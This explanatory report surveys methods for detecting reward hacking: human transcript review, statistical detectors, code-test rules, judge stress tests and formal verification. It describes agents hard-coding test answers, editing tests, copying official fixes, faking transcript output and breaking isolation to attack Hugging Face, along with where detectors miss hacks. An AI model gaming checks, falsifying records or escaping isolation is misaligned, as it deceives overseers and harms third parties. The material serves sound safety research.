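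In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tried to make the hacks harder to see. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic coding transcripts covering 54 kinds of hack, with instructions to make each hack emerge gradually. Three software engineers who use coding agents daily then independently judged whether each transcript contained a hack, and of what kind. Their agreement on whether there was a hack, measured by kappa, was 0.776. They rated the difficulty of detection at about 2.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

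Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well even on hacks that a reader can recognise only by understanding the task's purpose, while language models struggled with them. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached a detection score of 63% (an average of F1 scores, which combine precision and recall). The comparison favours people, though, because the engineers' judgements supplied the correct answers and the researchers discarded the transcripts that the engineers rejected, about 19% of those they reviewed. A hack too subtle for any of the engineers to notice could not be labelled as a hack in the dataset.

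A fair test of how many hacks people catch needs a record of the hacks that doesn't depend on reviewers. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) create such a record in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They add a simulated file system to text games and plant opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the solution. When an agent opens that file, the software records a hack. They built this to replace inspection by experts, which they consider unscalable, but researchers could also use it to test people by showing them the transcripts without the record and counting how many of the recorded hacks they find.

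### Unlisted hacks and labels for other detectors

A person reading transcripts can notice behaviour that nobody listed in advance, whereas the software that Roth and colleagues built recognises only the hacks they planted, which come in four kinds. While labelling transcripts for MALT, METR's reviewers came across hard-coded answers, brute-force searches and agents remarking that they were being evaluated, and added labels for these. In another transcript, an agent asked to make a training script run faster linked to the existing reference model and presented it as the newly trained one. A rule could catch that trick the next time, but someone first has to understand that the task required training a model and that the agent hadn't trained one.

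People also supply the labels that researchers use to score other detectors. Quan and colleagues tested model judges on human-reviewed transcripts from MALT and from the dataset by Deshpande and colleagues, among other sources. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) compares three model judges with a person's labels on 150 episodes to select one for labelling how openly agents' reasoning acknowledged their hacks. Labelling a sample takes far less reading than labelling every episode, and it may be the most efficient use of a reviewer's time.

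Errors in human labels distort every score based on them, and the distortion can be large when hacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes are hacks, and reviewers mislabel 5% of the hacks and 5% of the honest episodes. They would label 95 hacks correctly and 45 honest episodes as hacks, making 140 in all. A perfect detector would flag the 100 real hacks, which include only 95 of the 140 labelled ones, so its measured recall would be 68%.

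### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test asked each agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents began looking for ways to trick the scoring program. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Earning a pass without doing the task is the same behaviour as reward hacking, although this happened during an evaluation rather than in training.

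Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files over six days at OpenAI's offices.

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even a transcript of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all 1,300 at that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 32 person-years. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days have 216 hours in total, enough to read about four transcripts.

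So the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. The model searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and rated what it found. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with selected parts of many transcripts. The analysis agents chose most of those parts, OpenAI researchers suggested some, and others were picked at random. In describing its methods, METR does not quantify how much people read. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several searches.

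Delegating analysis to agents introduced errors. One agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one summary did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading description. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that people could not have done a similar investigation unaided in the time available.

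The investigators did not originally search for agents tampering with their own transcripts, and an early search for deception missed it. After follow-up analysis uncovered some examples, they added a search for tampering and found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total. The agents had found ways to make a transcript record a false result for a command. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one, which an attentive reader could catch. If an agent had used the same method to fake a plausible result, a person could have read the whole transcript and still missed it.

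## Why do simple rules and statistics raise so many false alarms?

Heuristic detectors avoid the main problem with manual inspection because a computer can apply a simple rule to every episode in a training run. But these rules only measure features that often accompany hacking, such as an unusually high score or an edited test file, and honest episodes sometimes have the same features.

Shihab and colleagues built six detectors of this kind. They trained agents with five algorithms, using ten random seeds per combination of algorithm and environment, in 15 environments: five Atari games, four simulated robots, three navigation tasks and three environments designed to provoke hacking. Before scoring, a panel of researchers and practitioners agreed on a true objective for each environment, such as completing a game or, for robots, using energy efficiently.

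### Six detectors

The first detector divides an episode's proxy reward by its true reward and compares the result with the median for normal episodes:

$$\rho_{\text{baseline}} = \text{median}\left(\frac{R_{\text{proxy}}}{R_{\text{true}}}\right).$$

The detector flags the episode if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current ratio and this baseline exceeds 0.3. The divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, but Shihab and colleagues don't explain how they turn a ratio into a distribution. Suppose a racing boat normally earns 1,000 points per lap, which gives a ratio of 1,000. A boat that circles in a lagoon for 1,200 points and covers a tenth of the course has a ratio of 12,000. A boat that legitimately collects 500 points and then sinks at the same spot has a ratio of 5,000, which is also far above normal.

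The second detector looks for tampering with the reward. It summarizes each episode's rewards with ten numbers, including their mean, variance, trend and largest jump, and gives these to an isolation forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values until each episode is alone. Episodes with unusual values take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher anomaly scores. The detector flags episodes that score above the 90th percentile of scores in its training data.

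The third detector tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50-step windows. It learns the expected correlation early in training and raises an alarm when the current correlation is more than 0.5 below it.

The fourth learns which actions normally follow which, then measures how surprising a new sequence of $N$ actions is. Its measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(a_i \mid a_{i-2},\, a_{i-1})},$$

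where $P$ is the probability of action $a_i$ given the two actions before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the actions were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among four equally likely options. The detector flags an episode more than two standard deviations above the mean.

The fifth is a standard outlier rule for scores. It takes the range that contains the middle half of normal scores and flags any score that falls outside that range by more than three times its width. If the middle half lies between 100 and 140, the rule flags scores above 260 or below −20.

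The sixth looks for tampering with the reward code rather than for unusual statistics. It compares checksums, which are short values that change when the data changes, and traces the program's requests to the operating system for signs of unauthorized access. It can only catch agents that alter how the reward is computed, so it would miss the circling boat, which did not.

A weighted vote combines the six into one decision, giving more weight to detectors that are confident or have been accurate in the past.

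### Unusual is not the same as hacked

The isolation forest, the perplexity rule and the outlier rule all flag episodes for being unusual. A threshold at the 90th percentile flags a tenth of the data used to set it, however many hacks that data contains. If none of the reference episodes are hacks, all of those alarms are false. If 21.3% are hacks, as in the expert-labelled episodes, flagging a tenth can catch at most 47% of the hacks, even if every hack scores higher than every other episode.

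An agent that finds a better honest strategy also behaves unusually, which can trigger a false alarm. Akter and colleagues examined 50 of the ensemble's false alarms. In 42% of them, the agent was trying a new but legitimate strategy. Another 28% came from environments whose rewards naturally vary a lot, which set off the tampering detector. In 18%, the agent was bad at its task.

In one case from the first group, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah tried moving backwards early in training, and the perplexity detector flagged the unusual sequence of actions. The attempt eventually led to a 12% improvement in energy efficiency, which was part of the robots' true objective. If the developers had discarded the flagged episodes, they might have lost this improvement.

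Shihab and colleagues found that hacking mostly emerged between episodes 200 and 800, once agents were capable enough to find exploits. Agents explore most before then, so the detectors raise many of their alarms when hacking is least common. Akter and colleagues suggest using different thresholds early and late in training but did not test this.

Loosening a threshold to avoid false alarms lets more hacks through. In a simulated recommendation system, an agent drifted slowly towards clickbait. Experts recognised this as hacking, but the agent's divergence reached only 0.24, below the threshold of 0.30. Among 50 missed hacks that Akter and colleagues examined, 38% similarly had a real but small gap between proxy and true reward. Another 22% developed too gradually for detectors that use short windows. Some hacks may not look unusual at all. The boat in OpenAI's example scored only 20% more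 than human players, so an outlier rule on scores would probably have missed it. Its repeated left turns may not be a surprising sequence of actions in a boat race either.

### Distance from a trusted policy

An earlier experiment had shown how unreliable such measures can be. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic and COVID policy. In one traffic task, the true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones kept it waiting on the ramp forever because this let the many cars already on the highway drive faster.

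Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could find the bad policies without seeing the true reward. One of the researchers used the true reward to label each policy acceptable or problematic and dropped the ambiguous ones. This left 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. The detector also received a trusted policy that people had checked and found to perform acceptably.

The detector runs the unknown policy and asks at regular intervals what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two policies' probabilities for each possible action, and $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

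$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the policies agree exactly. Its mean over an episode serves as the anomaly score.

This score did well on one traffic task, with an AUROC of 0.889. On the COVID task its AUROC was 0.452, slightly worse than guessing. That task had six problematic and seven acceptable policies, and the problematic policy had the higher score in only 19 of the 42 possible pairs. Using the range of a related distance instead of the mean raised the COVID result to 0.881 but lowered the result on another task from 0.746 to 0.571. Every detector that Pan and colleagues report fell below 0.6 on at least one of the five tasks, and they had no rule for choosing the right detector in advance.

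The individual scores are rough because the numbers of policies are small, but the basic difficulty doesn't depend on those scores. Distance from the trusted policy measures only how different a policy is, so a much better policy can be just as far away as a much worse one.

### Detectors that need the true reward

Two of the six detectors, the ratio and correlation detectors, avoid this problem by using the true reward as an input. They also contribute the most to the ensemble's precision. When Shihab and colleagues removed the ratio detector, precision fell from 78.4% to 72.1%, and removing the correlation detector lowered it to 73.4%. Removing any one of the other four lowered it by at most 1.6 points.

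Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs a well-defined true objective, which limits where the ensemble is useful. A developer who can measure the true objective in every episode could often find hacks without it, by looking for high proxy reward and low true reward. Developers may still have reason to train on a proxy in such cases, because some objectives are easy to measure but hard to train on. An untrained agent may never finish a game, for example, and so never receive a reward to learn from. But for an essay, a medical answer or a large piece of software, no one has a true reward to put into the formula.

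The correlation between proxy and true reward can mislead even when the true reward is available. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 episodes for policies early and late in training. It was usually lower for the trained policies but still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. Only one of their tasks had a negative correlation. A detector that flags only a drop of 0.5 could raise no alarm throughout such a run. The correlation can also be undefined over short windows, because it requires both rewards to vary, and a true reward for finishing a game stays constant for most of an episode.

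### What happens to precision when hacks are rare

On the episodes labelled by experts, the full ensemble had 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, while a simple threshold on a ratio had 42.3% precision and 65.1% recall. Several general anomaly detection methods scored in between, including an LSTM autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal episodes and flags those it reconstructs badly.

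Shihab and colleagues don't give false positive rates with these results, but they follow from the figures if the test episodes had the study's overall base rate of 21.3%. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate. Flagged hacks then make up a share $r\pi$ of all episodes, and flagged honest episodes a share $f(1-\pi)$, so precision is

$$P = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f = \frac{r\pi(1-P)}{P(1-\pi)}.$$

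For the ensemble,

$$f = \frac{0.817 \times 0.213 \times 0.216}{0.784 \times 0.787} \approx 0.061.$$

The ensemble therefore flags about 6% of honest episodes, and the ratio threshold flags about 24%. If recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, the first formula also gives each method's precision at lower rates of hacking.

| Method | Precision in the study | Recall | Implied false positive rate | Precision if 1% are hacks | Precision if 0.1% are hacks |
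|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-detector ensemble | 78.4% | 81.7% | 6.1% | 12% | 1.3% |
| LSTM autoencoder | 72.4% | 67.1% | 6.9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| Isolation forest alone | 70.1% | 64.5% | 7.4% | 8% | 0.9% |
| One-class SVM (a boundary drawn around normal episodes) | 68.7% | 62.3% | 7.7% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Random forest (trained on the experts' labels) | 61.2% | 58.9% | 10.1% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Ratio threshold | 42.3% | 65.1% | 24.0% | 3% | 0.3% |

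At a base rate of 0.1%, about 75 of the ensemble's alarms are false for each real hack.

These figures may be optimistic. In a later paper, Akter and colleagues report an overall false positive rate of 18% for the same ensemble, without explaining how they calculated it. At a 21.3% base rate, that would give a precision of about 55%, which is lower than the published figure. Perhaps the 18% refers to something else, or the test episodes contained more hacks than the full set. If the 18% is correct, precision at a 1% base rate would be closer to 4% than 12%.

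The detectors also performed worse when the researchers tuned them on one family of environments and tested them on another. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from around 0.8 to between 0.64 and 0.72.

A base rate of 21.3% is high, partly because three of the environments were built to encourage hacking. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an AI model for office work, describes a much lower rate. An audit of 4,352 complete episodes confirmed four hacks, or about 0.09%, all from repeated attempts at the same task. A detector with the ensemble's error rates would have flagged about 265 honest episodes in that audit and probably three of the four hacks.

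Other agents hack far more often. Gray Swan measured a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and at that rate a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of 96%. Heuristics therefore raise too many false alarms in some training runs but not in others, and a developer who doesn't know the base rate can't tell which kind of run they have.

Raising the threshold helps somewhat. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter setting would give a precision of 85% to 90% and a recall of 65% to 70%. At a 1% base rate, that precision would fall to roughly 17% to 25%. For half the alarms to be real with recall still at 81.7%, the false positive rate would have to be 0.8% at a 1% base rate and 0.08% at a 0.1% base rate.

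A detector with low precision can still be useful because it reduces how much a reviewer has to read. Suppose a run has 59,000 episodes and 59 of them are hacks. The ensemble would flag about 3,600 episodes, including 48 of the hacks, and miss the other 11. At ten minutes each, reading the flagged episodes would take about 600 hours, compared with more than 9,800 for the whole run.

### Rules for code

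For coding agents, developers often use more specific rules. One such rule can use Gabor and colleagues' hidden tests to flag any program that passes every visible test but fails at least one hidden test. This rule would catch the hard-coded prime program.

Comparing a program's results on visible and hidden tests is a practical version of comparing proxy and true reward. The visible tests are the proxy, and the hidden tests are a second, imperfect measure of whether the program works.

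The rule flagged 14 of the 462 programs that Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI submitted. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristic solutions, which Gabor and colleagues count separately. The other four were honest programs that each failed just one hidden test. Three of them were too slow, and one overlooked an unusual case.

Four false alarms among roughly 400 honest programs is a false positive rate of about 1%, much lower than the ensemble's. But hacks were rare here too, so half of the alarms were not for reward hacking as Gabor and colleagues define it.

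The rule also missed about half of the known hacks, which the results tables imply totalled 14. Four of the missed hacks passed all the tests, including the hidden ones, and three failed even the visible tests. Claude Code sometimes hard-coded only a few answers, which wasn't enough to pass. *hacktrace* similarly notes that if the training examples include only successful exploits, nothing trains the detector to recognise failed attempts. Those failures matter to someone studying an agent's tendencies, though perhaps not to a developer who only wants to protect the reward.

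Hidden tests can also miss incorrect programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all of the benchmark's tests, including the hidden ones, because no test covered the inputs on which those programs were wrong.

Gabor and colleagues' other rule flags any change to the test files, including deletion. It caught one case they labelled a hack, in which Gemini had altered the test script. It also flagged five or six cases (the paper gives both numbers) in which Gemini deleted the script after its program had passed. The programs were correct, and Gemini probably deleted the scripts because it had been trained to clean up temporary files. The rule can't detect hard-coded answers, which go into the solution file, so it missed 13 of the 14 hacks.

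The same rule catches much more on newer models. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* reran nine of the problems with faulty tests on eight models from 2026. Without any intervention, 85 of 360 episodes contained hacks, and 35 of those 85 involved changes to the test files. The study counts any such change as a hack, even if the agent's solution is correct, so the rule can't raise a false alarm under that definition. But Gabor and colleagues observe that correcting a faulty test so that it accepts every valid answer could be harmless or even desirable.

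### Innocent reasons to trigger a rule

An honest agent has many more ways to look suspicious in a larger software project. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small coding agent and tested it on real bug reports from public software projects. The researchers searched 2,499 of its episodes for signs of hacking, using rules that covered its commands, its changes to test files and its claims of success. The rules flagged 546 episodes. A model judge reviewed these and upheld 31, a precision of 5.7%. If the unflagged episodes were all honest, the false positive rate was about 21%.

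According to a caption elsewhere in the paper, the agent attempted to hack in 3.07% of episodes, or about 77, which does not match the figure of 31. Even if all 77 were among the flagged episodes, precision would be only 14%.

The most common false alarms came from agents reading a project's revision history. Programmers often look there at earlier versions of the code to find out when a bug appeared. In the test environment, the history also contained later versions, including the official fix. Copying the fix is cheating, but the command for doing so can look almost the same as one for reading an old version. Kim and colleagues therefore had the judge compare the date of the retrieved version with the date of the bug report's code. They warn against using issue numbers for this, because projects sometimes number bug reports and code changes separately, so an issue with a higher number may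 be years older.

Changes to tests are similarly ambiguous. In one task, an existing test expected an error when a program asked for the minimum of an empty list of arguments. The correct fix removed that error, so the agent rightly rewrote the test to expect an answer. A rule that looks for removed error checks would flag this. In another project, about 200 of 220 submitted changes included identical edits to configuration files that came from the test environment, not the agent.

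Kim and colleagues deliberately made the rules broad to miss as few hacks as possible, leaving the judge to sort the flagged episodes. The rules reduced the judge's reading by 78%, but neither the judge nor a person examined the 1,953 unflagged episodes, so the number of hacks the rules missed is unknown.

Some researchers measure the gap between visible and hidden test scores instead of flagging episodes. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for long programming projects. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine them as a real user would. Every leading agent it tested passed nearly all the visible tests, but a gap remained on the hidden ones. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

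A gap can also appear without reward hacking, when an agent builds each feature properly but fails to make them work together. Smaller models had larger gaps, which might mean that they hack more or just that they are worse at programming. The gap shows that the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, but someone still has to read the code to find out why.

### Changing the format and keeping the content

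Akter and colleagues introduced the Evaluator Stress Test in 2026 to address the objection that unusual behaviour may be honest. It examines why an output scored well rather than whether it is unusual. The main version applies to language models rewarded by a judge that scores their writing. Such judges often prefer certain formats, so a model can learn to add headings and bullet points without improving the answer.

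The test makes two sets of variants of each output $y$, with five in each set. Format variants keep the meaning but change the presentation, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, with the length held to within 5%. Content variants keep the presentation but paraphrase the text or reduce it to its key information. If $J$ is the judge's score, the average loss from each kind of change is

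$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y) = \mathbb{E}[J(y) - J(T_{\text{fmt}}(y))], \qquad \Delta_{\text{cnt}}(y) = \mathbb{E}[J(y) - J(T_{\text{cnt}}(y))],$$

where $T_{\text{fmt}}$ and $T_{\text{cnt}}$ make the changes. The test then calculates the share of the total loss that comes from format:

$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y)}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y) + \Delta_{\text{cnt}}(y) + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Akter and colleagues flag outputs with $G$ above 0.6. In one of their examples, a clear and accurate summary lost 0.08 points when its format changed and 0.15 when its content changed. Its $G$ is about 0.35, so the test does not flag it.

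Akter and colleagues state that $G$ always lies between 0 and 1, but their example of a hack gives a value of about 1.6. That output lost 0.31 points when its format changed and gained 0.12 when its content changed. They don't explain how they handle negative values.

Paraphrasing can also cause false alarms. A good paraphrase has the same meaning as the original, so a good judge should give it nearly the same score. $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is then close to zero, and even a slight effect of format can push $G$ towards 1, which could trigger the test on an honest answer.

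The method also depends on the variants preserving meaning. Akter and colleagues check this with software that measures how similar two texts are and whether each implies the other. About 94% of format changes pass. The false positive rate is 6.2% for outputs whose variants pass and 18.3% for those whose variants fail. Summaries are a particular problem because they are so dense that a small change in wording can alter their meaning.

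When the audit is inconclusive, a fallback procedure sends samples to people or checks whether names and key phrases survived the change. This lowers the false positive rate to 4.2%. Akter and colleagues estimate that the human checks take about 25 minutes per training run, which is modest, but the test then relies partly on manual inspection. A stricter audit could reduce the rate to 3.1% without the extra checks, but it would also lower recall from 78.6% to 71.3%.

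This false positive rate of 6.2% is almost the same as the six-detector ensemble's, so precision would be similarly low when hacks are rare. With a recall of 78.6%, it would be about 11% if 1% of outputs were hacks. That recall may be slightly too high, because the overall precision and recall that Akter and colleagues report, 74.2% and 78.6%, are identical to the figures for their best combination of task and judge. Another table gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system.

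The stress test can only find hacks that depend on the features it changes. It caught only 12% to 18% of the confident falsehoods, flattering agreement and invented citations that Akter and colleagues tried it on, which survive a change of format. Their correlation tracker caught 67% to 71%, but it needs human scores to compare with the judge's. For the hard-coded prime program, an equivalent stress test would change the test inputs, which hidden tests already do.

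Akter and colleagues also report that the stress test has a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% in reinforcement learning. The 2025 study gave the same figures for the six-detector ensemble on the same 2,156 episodes, and the results for each category of hacking also match. The appendix to Akter and colleagues' paper describes the same six detectors with the same thresholds, and none of their formulas involves changing the environment and measuring the reward again. The paper therefore offers no separate evidence that the stress test works on games or robots.

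## What can formal verification prove about a trained policy, and at what cost?

Manual inspection and heuristic detectors examine past episodes, while formal verification examines the policy network itself. A proof covers every input in its range, which makes verification appealing for detecting rare hacks that a person reading a sample of episodes can easily miss.

A solver takes a trained network $f$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, and checks whether $f$ maps any input in $\mathcal{X}$ to an output in $\mathcal{Y}$.

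$$\exists\, x \in \mathcal{X} \ \text{ such that } \ f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}\,?$$

In one aircraft property that Katz and colleagues tested, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every situation where another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and approaching at high speed. $\mathcal{Y}$ contains every output where "clear of conflict" is the best-scoring advice. The network has the property if no input in $\mathcal{X}$ produces an output in $\mathcal{Y}$. Otherwise, the solver returns such an input as a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on it to confirm the violation.

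### Two cases for every unit

Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, works on networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum $u$ of the values in the previous layer and outputs $z = \max(0, u)$.

Without the maximum, the whole network would be a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, could then find an input that satisfies the equations and the limits on inputs and outputs, or show that none exists. With the maximum, each unit has two linear cases. It is either active, with $u \geq 0$ and $z = u$, or inactive, with $u \leq 0$ and $z = 0$. Once a solver assumes one of these cases for every unit, the problem is linear again.

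A network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 units in each aircraft network, which is too many for any computer to check one at a time.

Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only as a last resort. It treats $u$ and $z$ as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while:

1. Set every variable to zero.
2. If a variable is outside its permitted range, move it inside and adjust other variables to keep the linear equations true.
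3. If all variables are in range but some unit has $z \neq \max(0, u)$, change $u$ or $z$ so that they agree. This may push another variable out of range, in which case return to step 2.
4. If the same unit has needed repair five times, split it. Solve the problem once with the unit active and, if that fails, once with it inactive.
5. Stop when every condition holds, which gives a counterexample, or when every branch ends in a contradiction, which proves the property.

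The solver also narrows the range of each variable as it runs. If it derives that $u$ must be positive, that unit is active in every remaining case and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for these ranges to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

### A network with two hidden units

Their worked example is small enough to solve by hand. The network has one input $x$, two hidden units and one output $y$:

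$$u_1 = x, \qquad u_2 = -x, \qquad y = z_1 + z_2 = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Suppose that $x$ can take any value from 0 to 1 and that outputs from 0.5 to 1 are forbidden. Reluplex looks for a forbidden output as follows.

| Step | $x$ | $u_1$ | $z_1$ | $u_2$ | $z_2$ | $y$ | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
| Raise $y$, and $z_1$ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $z_1 \neq \max(0, u_1)$ |
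| Raise $u_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $u_1 \neq x$ |
| Raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $u_2 \neq -x$ |
| Lower $u_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The input 0.5 produces the forbidden output 0.5, so the property fails. Two units could have required four cases, but the solver found the answer without splitting either one. (Katz and colleagues describe the output as always equal to the input. It is really the absolute value of the input, which is the same thing between 0 and 1.)

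### Running times on the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each, while none of the other solvers solved more than three. Gurobi was fast on the problems it could solve without splitting but ran out of time on the rest.

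The table below gives the full results of the main test. Each time is the total for all the networks on which that property was tested.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow aircraft: "clear" scores within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 (the 41 proofs) | 1,522,384 |
| Distant, slow aircraft: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
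| Aircraft ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| Aircraft ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| Aircraft sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | | |
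| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| Aircraft nearby, last advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| Aircraft far away, last advice "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Checking the first property took about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. But the time needed varies greatly between properties, partly, it seems, because their input ranges differ in size. The two properties about an aircraft directly ahead cover a narrow range of distances and angles, and each took about 5 to 11 minutes per network. The single-network property that timed out covers every angle and every distance up to about 60,000 feet.

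A second experiment shows the effect more clearly. Katz and colleagues chose five inputs and tried to prove that the advice stayed the same when each measurement changed by up to $\delta$. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds with $\delta = 0.01$ and about four hours with $\delta = 0.1$. This matters for reward hacking because a developer who doesn't know where a hack might occur would want to cover a wide range of inputs.

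### The worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that the basic question is NP-complete for ReLU networks when the limits on inputs and outputs are linear. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of which at least one must hold, and the problem is to find true or false values that satisfy all the clauses. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU can test a clause with conditions $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

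$$c = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)).$$

The value of $c$ is 0 if all three are 0, and exactly 1 if one or more are 1. The results for $m$ clauses add up to $m$ only if every clause holds, so a solver that could quickly decide whether the output can reach $m$ could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

The proof needs one more step because the network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1. If every input were 0.5, each clause would add up to 1.5 and seem to be satisfied. Katz and colleagues add units meant to rule out such values, but the formula they print allows them. Requiring $x - \max(0, 2x - 1) = 0$ for each input fixes this by leaving only 0 and 1, so the theorem holds.

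NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, so it doesn't show that a particular trained policy is hard to verify. The splits in the aircraft test suggest that real networks can be much easier than the worst case.

### Bounds instead of cases

Most leading solvers now start with bound propagation, which calculates limits on the network's possible outputs. Suppose the two-unit network takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and must not output more than 1.5. Each hidden unit outputs between 0 and 1, so bound propagation gives an upper limit of 2 for their sum. The real maximum is 1 because the two units are never both active, but the calculation ignores the connection between them.

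The solver returns "unknown" because its calculated range of possible outputs includes forbidden ones that the network may never produce. A loose bound can't lead to a false proof, because the calculated range always contains every real output. If that range has no forbidden outputs, the network can't produce any.

Branch and bound resolves many of the unknowns. The solver divides the problem into parts and calculates new bounds for each. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. Neither part contains a forbidden output, which proves the property. In the worst case, the number of parts still grows exponentially.

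Better bounds reduce the need for branching. Instead of tracking only the highest and lowest value of each unit, a solver can enclose the ReLU between straight lines. For $u$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0, u)$ is never above the line $(u + 1)/2$. Applying this to both units gives

$$y \;\leq\; \frac{x + 1}{2} + \frac{-x + 1}{2} = 1,$$

which proves the property without any branching. The lines keep track of the fact that one unit rises as the other falls. Calculations like this are mostly multiplication and addition over whole layers, so graphics processors can do them very quickly.

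### What solvers could prove in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests solvers on shared instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two people built in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, solved 92%. PyRAT came third with 79%.

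The competition reused the ten aircraft properties, testing the first four on all 45 networks. With a limit of 116 seconds per instance, the top three tools each solved all 186 instances. Judging by their order and verdicts, the first 45 results appear to be for the property that took 110 hours and timed out on four networks in 2017. PyRAT proved each of these 45 instances in under three seconds. The hardware was also faster, but much of the improvement must come from better methods.

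This weakens the claim that formal verification needs too much computation, at least for small policies. A solver's running time doesn't depend on the number of training episodes. The solver has to run again whenever training changes the policy, but at a few seconds per property, a team could check every saved version of a network this small and find the first one that violates the property.

Larger networks gave mixed results.

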